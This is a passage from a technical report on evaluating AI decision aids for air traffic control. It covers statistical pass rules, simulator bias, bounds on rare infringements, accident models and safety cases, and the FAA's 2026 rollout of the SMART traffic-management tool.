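With several measures, the risk of a wrong decision depends on the rule for passing. Suppose an aid is unacceptable on five independent measures, each tested at the 5% level. If it needs to pass on only one of them, the chance of a false pass is up to 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. Testing each measure at 1% brings this back to about 5%. If the aid has to pass on all five, no correction is necessary, but with 80% power for each measure, a good aid would pass all five only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 45 controllers instead of 25.

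The provider should name one or two decisive measures, such as the time at which controllers resolve conflicts and the number of missed exit altitudes, and treat the other comparisons as exploratory. Exploratory comparisons can suggest why an aid passed or failed and what to test next. The trial report should include all of them, with confidence intervals and each controller's results. An exploratory finding can also justify stopping. If three of twelve controllers overlook the same kind of conflict when the aid is on, the provider should investigate without waiting for a statistically significant result.

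O'Hara and colleagues expect the measures to agree. If some pass and others fail, the evaluators have to find out whether the cause is the design, a fault in the test or too small a sample. If the sample is too small, O'Hara and colleagues recommend collecting more data, but the plan should provide for this. A team that tests twelve controllers at the 5% level, adds twelve more if the aid fails and then tests all 24 at 5% has about an 8% risk of a false pass. A slightly stricter threshold at both stages keeps the risk at 5%.

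They also warn that people recheck unfavourable results more carefully than favourable ones. An independent analyst should therefore check every calculation, including those that led to a pass.

Missing runs also need a rule. If the simulator crashes for reasons unrelated to the aid, the controller can repeat the run with a spare scenario. If there is no time for that, a mixed model can still use that controller's other runs. But if two of twelve controllers give up because the aid floods them with advisories, those runs should count as failures, because leaving them out would remove the aid's worst results. Where the cause is unclear, the team can repeat the analysis with the worst plausible values and see whether the aid still passes.

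### When scenarios outnumber crews

Statistical analysis is less useful when a trial has many different scenarios and few crews. Kim reports in the NEA proceedings that three crews tested the control room design for the Korean reactors Shin Hanul 1 and 2 in December 2014, each working through seven scenarios of one to two hours. That gives three results per scenario. If one crew in five would fail a particular scenario, three crews would all pass it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

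Averages can also mislead, because crews can deviate from them for good but different reasons. O'Hara and colleagues point out that operators may deliberately exceed a prescribed rate of change to prevent a reactor from shutting down automatically. The analysis should check whether any single run leaves the acceptable range. O'Hara and Wachtel therefore recommend statistical tests where the data allow them, and otherwise a documented judgment of whether the remaining margin is large enough. If crews have five minutes for an action, times of 2:10, 2:40 and 3:00 are reassuring. Times of 2:10, 3:30 and 4:50 also meet the limit, but a slightly slower crew would miss it.

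In the NEA proceedings, Skraaning, of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, regards checking results against criteria as only a first step. He says evaluators then have to weigh many detailed findings together, as a court weighs evidence, and he doubts that any formula can replace this judgment.

Notte instead complains that statistics on small samples can produce contradictory conclusions and mainly serve to make everyone feel confident. He would put more weight on experts' assessments of how well crews handled each scenario, though he accepts that regulators may not be satisfied without statistics. His warning about small samples is justified, but it also applies to an expert's assessment of three crews, and a wide confidence interval at least makes the weakness visible.

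In case-by-case review, reviewers who want a design to pass can explain away almost any bad run. Honest experts make errors too, and Lau suspects that they judge familiar events more accurately than unforeseen ones. He proposes recording crews' performance during their mandatory annual simulator training. Evaluators could then see how much experts' ratings vary and compare the few results from a validation with these records.

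An asymmetric rule would make a failed trial harder to excuse. The reviewers may turn a statistical pass into a failure if they find a serious problem in a single run, but they may not turn a failure into a pass without new runs. They can exclude a run spoiled by a pseudo-pilot's mistake, but only if they decide to do so before they learn its condition and result. Some good aids will need a second trial, because this rule treats performance as unacceptable until someone has shown otherwise.

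## What simulator results can and cannot show about operational safety

Even if a conflict adviser passes a well-designed trial, the provider cannot tell from the results how many separation infringements to expect in a year of live traffic. The provider may still be able to conclude that there will be fewer infringements with the aid than without it, which requires much less of the simulator.

### Right order, wrong rates

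A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if the values match those in live operation. It has relative validity if it puts the conditions in the right order, even if all the values are wrong. Suppose controllers in a simulator have 80 infringements per 100 hours without an aid and 40 with it. Live traffic could then turn out in several ways (all figures are invented):

| Live rate without the aid | Live rate with the aid | What carries over from the simulator |
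| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 40 | The rates themselves |
| 2 | 1 | The order and the percentage reduction |
| 2 | 1.8 | The order only |
| 2 | 3 | Nothing |

Most providers know roughly how many infringements they have today. If they expect the aid to halve that number because it did so in the simulator, they are assuming that the simulator predicts the size of the effect (the second row). Evidence that the simulator ranks options in the right order does not justify that assumption.

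In Braunschweig, pairs of controllers had seven infringements in 8.6 hours of baseline runs, or one every 74 minutes. No provider would keep a sector open with such a record, so the rates lack absolute validity. Hunger and colleagues used them only to compare conditions, which requires relative validity. Relative validity is plausible but remains an assumption until someone records single controllers using these tools in live traffic.

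Few studies compare the same work in a simulator and in a live control room. In nuclear power, Shirley and Smidts found in *Bridging the Simulator Gap* that researchers widely acknowledge simulator bias but have not dealt with it systematically. They had to take their list of possible biases from research on flight, driving and anaesthesia simulators.

A provider can do part of the comparison itself, because controllers work without the aid both in live operations and in the simulator's baseline condition. It can compare live recordings from the same sector with the baseline runs to see how early controllers accept aircraft, how long they talk on the radio and how far ahead they resolve conflicts. If they resolve conflicts six minutes ahead at work but four minutes ahead in the simulator, the organisers know that the simulator distorts this measure even without an aid. They can check the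 effect of the aid only after its introduction, by comparing the change in live data with the change predicted from the trial. Providers rarely seem to publish such follow-ups, though even a few would be very useful to organisers of future trials.

### Estimating the bias in nuclear simulators

Shirley and Smidts divide simulator bias into two groups. Environmental biases come from physical differences, such as a touchscreen in place of a switch. Motivational biases arise because people know that the situation is artificial. The five motivational biases on their list could all affect a trial of an AI aid:

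| Bias | Behaviour in the simulator | Possible effect on the trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypervigilance | People are unusually careful because someone is watching or because they expect trouble | They catch wrong advice that they would miss at work |
| Cavalier behaviour | People take less care because nothing real is at stake | They accept advice without checking it |
| Incentive effect | A reward or grade increases effort | They check more than they would on an ordinary day |
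| Prominent hypothesis | People expect a particular fault and look for it | They find that fault quickly and overlook others |
| Policy response | People follow the rules more strictly than at work | They complete a cross-check that they normally skip |

Some of these effects are common. In a study of simulated anaesthesia that Shirley and Smidts cite, the anaesthetists expected something to go wrong in at least 64% of the scenarios and paid too much attention to the monitors in nearly 70%. A camera distracted them in 26%. The usual remedy is to keep participants occupied with ordinary work. The anaesthetists supervised a junior colleague, and a nuclear crew can carry out a maintenance procedure before the simulated accident begins.

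Shirley and Smidts analysed 41 sessions with 30 student operators at Ohio State University to find out how strongly motives affect performance. Some sessions were practice and others counted towards the final exam, which should make students more careful. Half of the crews faced only familiar accidents, and the rest faced a mix of familiar and unfamiliar ones. Students in the second year of the experiment had more training than those in the first. The researchers measured how long each crew took to recognise and diagnose the accident. They asked the students afterwards how real the session had felt, how prepared they were, whether they worried about their grades and which accidents they had expected.

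They converted the last answer into two scores, one for helpful bias and one for harmful bias. With four possible accidents, an unbiased student would give each a 25% chance. Suppose a student instead gives 50% to a burst steam generator tube, 50% to a broken steam line and nothing to the other two, and the tube bursts. The student helped their score by adding 25 points to the tube and taking 50 points from the other two accidents, which did not happen, but hurt it by adding 25 points to the steam line. Dividing by 150, the largest possible total, gives a helpful bias of 75 / 150 = 0.50 and a harmful bias of 25 / 150 ≈ 0.17.

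Structural equation modelling, a statistical technique, then estimates how much of each condition's effect occurs through these biases. For example, if crews diagnose accidents 40 seconds faster in the exam, the model might attribute 30 of those seconds to worry about grades.

Shirley and Smidts do not expect their students to represent experienced operators, and offer the experiment as a demonstration of the method. All 41 sessions took place in a simulator, so the model estimates how much motives matter there. Even if the experiment were repeated with professional crews, researchers would still need to find out how motives differ in a real plant.

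Organisers of an AI trial could still borrow the approach by asking controllers after each run how likely they had thought the aid was to make a serious mistake. If those who expected a mistake caught far more of them than those who didn't, the catch rate at work is probably lower than in the trial, because few people at work expect a mistake on a given day.

### Eleven hours without an infringement

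Even a simulator without any bias could not show that serious events are rare enough, because a trial is too short. If infringements occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

The 14 treatment runs in Braunschweig lasted 47 minutes each, about 11 hours in total, and had no infringements. The upper bound is therefore 3 / 11 ≈ 0.27 per hour, so the result is compatible with an infringement about every four hours.

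To show that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours, the organisers would need about 30,000 hours without an infringement, or about 38,000 runs of this length. At eight runs a day, including weekends, this would take 13 years. A single infringement would raise the requirement to about 47,000 hours. Even a system twice as good as required, with a true rate of one in 20,000 hours, would have only an e^(−1.5) ≈ 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without an infringement.

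The formula also treats all hours as interchangeable, although they came from seven controllers. Even if 35% of all controllers would have an infringement in two such runs, a random group of seven would have about a 5% chance (0.65⁷) of including none of them.

Hunger and colleagues base their claim that the concept increases safety on the comparison with the baseline. This comparison looks strong at first. If the condition made no difference, each of the seven infringements would have an 11 in 25 chance of falling in a baseline run, and the chance of all seven doing so would be only 0.44⁷ ≈ 0.3%.

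This calculation is far too optimistic because it assumes that the infringements were independent, when one overloaded pair can produce several in an hour. If each team is counted as one observation, there are only four, and even if all four teams did better with the tools, that result would occur by chance 6% of the time. Under the strict 1,000-foot limit, nine of the 14 infringements occurred in baseline runs, and even the optimistic calculation gives a 10% probability of nine or more by chance.

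Even a real difference would have several possible causes, since staffing, tools and data link all changed together. The "increased safety" in the paper's title therefore goes well beyond the data. Hunger and colleagues answer their research question more cautiously, writing that working alone "hardly" impairs safety, but eleven hours cannot establish even that for live traffic.

### What a three-day trial leaves out

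Some risks develop only after the trial is over, and more runs in the same week would not reveal them:

| What happens in service | Why a short trial misses it | How to look for it later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controllers get used to the aid over months | Participants have known it for days | Compare how they check advice after one, six and twelve months |
| Unaided skills fade | Participants arrive with fresh skills | Bring controllers back for unaided runs every year |
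| Fatigue builds up over a run of shifts | Participants are usually rested | Analyse errors by hour and shift |
| Quiet periods become boring | The script keeps participants busy | Record missed handovers in light traffic |
| Mistakes have real consequences | Nothing happens to anyone | Interview controllers after incidents |
| Developers update the software | The trial uses one frozen version | Repeat the tests for each important update |
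| Something happens that nobody scripted | Writers can include only what they think of | Collect reports of surprising advice |

Controllers see far fewer advisories in a simulator study than in service. At eight advisories an hour, a controller sees 40 in five hours of simulator runs and 8,000 in a year with 1,000 hours at the screen. If the aid is wrong once in 500 times, most participants will never see a natural error during the runs. A controller in service will see about 16 a year, separated by weeks of good advice.

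Controllers may check an aid's advice more carefully in live operations than in a simulator because lives depend on it. But over time they may also become more inclined to accept the advice to protect their careers. A controller who rejects it and then has an infringement may have to explain the decision to an investigator, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the software. This pressure barely exists in a trial.

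A trial with one sector also cannot show what happens when many sectors use the same aid. Hunger and colleagues list how several single controllers would interact as an unresolved question. If the aid fails in eight neighbouring sectors at once, each controller needs help from colleagues who are just as busy, and the eight planners who could once have helped are no longer in the room.

### From infringements to accident risk

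Collisions are so rare that even live operation provides little direct evidence about them. Safety analysts therefore use accident models, which connect an accident to more frequent events that come before it. One such model for mid-air collisions, which Hunger and colleagues take from the reference material for European air traffic research, runs from a planned conflict through an imminent infringement and an imminent collision to a near miss and finally a collision. At each stage, barriers can stop the sequence. In simplified form:

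accidents per hour = conflicts per hour × share that controllers fail to resolve × share that later barriers fail to stop.

The later barriers include a conflict alert on the controller's screen, the collision-avoidance system on board and the pilots' lookout. A simulator trial mainly provides evidence about how often controllers fail to resolve conflicts. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is one conflict an hour, controllers fail to resolve one in 10,000, and the later barriers fail to stop one in 10,000 of those. There would then be one accident in 100 million hours. If an aid halved the controllers' failure rate, the accident rate would also halve, provided that the conflict rate and the later barriers' failure rate stayed the same.

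An aid that halves separation infringements could still increase accidents, because the later barriers may fail more often. Without the aid, controllers who fail to resolve a conflict in time have often seen it and are still trying. With the aid, the remaining failures may be mostly conflicts that it missed and nobody noticed, so the controller cannot help at the last minute. If infringements fall from one in 10,000 hours to one in 20,000, but the later barriers fail in one case in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000, the accident rate rises from one in 100 million hours to one in 40 million, or two and a half times the original rate.

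Multiplying the factors also requires care because barriers can fail together. Hunger and colleagues mention the 2002 collision over Überlingen, caused partly by the high workload of a controller working alone. Technical work that night had also disabled the visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the controller instructed one crew to descend while its collision-avoidance system was issuing a climb command. Multiplying the separate failure rates of these barriers would have greatly underestimated the risk. An AI aid that uses the same radar data as the conflict alert can fail along with it, because one bad position report can cause errors in both.

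More elaborate models, such as TOPAZ, represent mathematically how people perceive and act, and estimate the accident risk of a whole scenario. They can include dependencies that a simple product leaves out, but their results are only as reliable as their assumptions about human behaviour. Hunger and colleagues did not use such a model, though they consider TOPAZ suitable for comparison with simulator results.

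Hazard analysis identifies what to put into the model. A team of controllers and engineers asks what could go wrong with the aid, what would follow and what would stop it. A safety case then sets out the argument that the system is safe enough for a specified use, with evidence for each claim. For a conflict adviser, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
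| At most 1% of advisories are wrong | Tests on recorded traffic | Future traffic resembles the recordings |
| Controllers reject most wrong advisories | Seeded errors in the simulator | They will check as carefully after a year |
| Later barriers work as well as before | Engineering analysis | The barriers and the aid do not share a fault |
| Staff will notice if the aid gets worse | A plan for monitoring in service | Controllers report errors that did no harm |

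The second row usually deserves the most suspicion. Suppose the aid gives eight advisories an hour, 1% of them wrong. In the trial, twelve controllers each face one seeded error; eleven reject it and one follows it. The best estimate is that a controller at work will follow a wrong advisory once in 150 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for the share of controllers who follow it runs from 0.2% to 38%, so the true figure could be anywhere between once in 6,000 hours and once in 32. This range reflects only the uncertainty from the small sample, not simulator bias or the effect of a year's habituation, and better tests of the software would not narrow it.

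Using results from earlier trials as well as the final one can strengthen the case. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* (2017), a paper on modernising nuclear control rooms, argues that a series of evaluations during the design provides more complete evidence of safety than a single evaluation of the finished system. This is convincing for displays, because each round can cover different tasks and reveal different faults, but less convincing for a learned model, because the early rounds tested versions that have since been replaced. The team would have to show that each early result still applies to the version it wants to introduce.

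### What European guidance asks for

EASA's guidance of March 2024 sets objectives for applicants instead of prescribing a number of runs or controllers. Broadly, applicants have to define the conditions in which the AI is supposed to work, show that the training data cover them, assess the safety consequences of errors, and show that people can use the system as intended. They also have to plan which data to record once the system is in service so that the safety assessment can continue. A simulator trial can provide some of the evidence on users and on the consequences of errors, but almost none on whether the training data are complete.

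In the European validation methodology, E-OCVM, the purpose of the safety case depends on the maturity of the concept. According to Hunger and colleagues, the safety case for an early concept serves as a basis for improvement, while that for a mature one should provide evidence of safety. They add that, when the methodology was last updated, nobody had found a safety case for an advanced research concept that met E-OCVM's requirements. If a trial report refers to E-OCVM, readers can therefore infer how the team organised its work, but not that a safety case exists.

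### Shadow mode and staged operation

Running the aid in shadow mode provides enough hours of traffic to test the software for rare faults. A centre with 20 sectors open for 16 hours a day handles 320 hours of traffic daily, or 30,000 hours in about three months. If a software fault never occurs in that time, its rate is probably below one per 10,000 hours for that season's traffic.

Shadow mode also exposes the aid to real weather, real data errors and unscripted situations. But because controllers do not act on the advice, shadow mode cannot show how they would use it. The advice is also hard to judge. If the aid recommends a left turn and the controller has already resolved the conflict with a climb, analysts cannot observe how the left turn would have worked, so they have to simulate it or ask experts.

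Staged operation tests controllers and the aid together on real traffic, with limits on the place, the hours or the number of aircraft. It can show habituation and the effects of real consequences if the stages last for months. Before each stage, the provider should decide what data to collect, which results allow the next stage and which require it to switch the aid off. Infringements alone would be a poor criterion, because a few weeks without one are weak evidence of safety. The provider can also track wrong advisories that controllers followed, late resolutions and alerts from the later barriers, which all occur more often.

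### SMART in the United States

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using an AI tool called SMART around Washington's three main airports. It analyses about 200 data streams, such as weather, flight plans and staffing, to predict congestion and recommend routes and departure times. Traffic managers use it to plan the flow of traffic across the airspace, and it does not separate aircraft. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a "planning layer" alongside existing systems. It is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

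Several people can stop a bad recommendation. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington review the AI's output and forward recommendations to the FAA's command centre in Virginia. The centre sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. A plan the managers approve can still reduce safety indirectly. For example, if a reroute sends twenty extra flights through a sector in half an hour, that sector's controller has to keep the aircraft apart.

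The FAA introduced the software quickly, launching it three months after announcing the contract with the supplier, Air Space Intelligence, on 22 June. CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) reports that in mid-June, when key functions still needed defining, an FAA adviser promised a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. Phillip Buckendorf, the supplier's chief executive, called the technology "commercially proven" in the contract announcement, the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026).

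Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers already use Flyways AI to plan flights. In Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), a manager at Alaska recalls that it took a while to convince the dispatchers that the tool was only an aid. Their experience is useful evidence that the software runs reliably and that professionals will work with it. It is weaker evidence about how a similar product would perform in national traffic management. One airline can move ten flights to an emptier route without changing the overall traffic much, but if the FAA moves a hundred, that route may fill up.

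The controllers' union, NATCA, said at the launch that it had not taken part in the design, testing or implementation of SMART and so could not speak to its effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. On 9 October, a group of lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and asked the FAA to pause. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they requested the results of tests in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages, and the criteria by which the FAA would judge a planned 90-day evaluation. They also cited a federal memorandum that classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact and asked whether the government had put SMART in this class. High-impact systems require testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and enough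 training for operators.

The replies mostly concern what the tool does. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, Buckendorf stresses that SMART does not automate air traffic control and that a human always decides. This addresses the fear that software will steer aircraft, but it does not show whether traffic managers notice bad recommendations. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that officials also said phased operational testing, training and assessments came before the wider rollout. The FAA does not appear to have published the results, or any simulator trial of SMART with traffic managers.

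Such a trial would be feasible. Traffic managers could plan several recorded days with and without SMART, including one day when SMART's weather data are wrong. Controllers could then work the resulting traffic in a second simulation, without knowing which plan had produced it. The first part would measure delays and how managers handle bad recommendations, and the second would show whether planning with SMART made controllers' work harder. Since SMART is meant to save time, the trial would only need to show non-inferiority on safety.

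On 10 November, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route centres. It reported that the tool had helped to reroute 180 flights since September, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four reroutes a day. The published figures do not show how the FAA estimated what would have happened without the reroutes, or whether other flights lost time because of them.

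Three days later, a nationwide ground stop of nearly five hours led to cancelled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* attributes the stop to a telecommunications problem at the FAA, so it is not evidence against SMART. In a letter of 24 November, House Democrats called the tool "largely untested" and complained that they had received no substantive proof that it had been validated.

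The expansion came 50 days into the planned 90. At a hearing on 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford said that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded it because users wanted to try it on other routes. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, he cited a safety officer assigned to the project and the tool's separation from controllers' systems, but named no benchmarks when a lawmaker asked for them. He also said that SMART's forecasts could have helped during a storm that forced 19 flights to divert. The FAA could test this claim by giving SMART only the data available before the storm and asking traffic managers to plan from its output.

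In staged operation, it is normal to use a tool live while still validating it, but the stages have to allow a comparison. The FAA could have added a few centres each month in random order and compared delays, reroutes and controllers' workload between centres that already had SMART and those still waiting. Because it included all 22 centres at once, it can now compare their results only with those from earlier months, when the weather and traffic were different.
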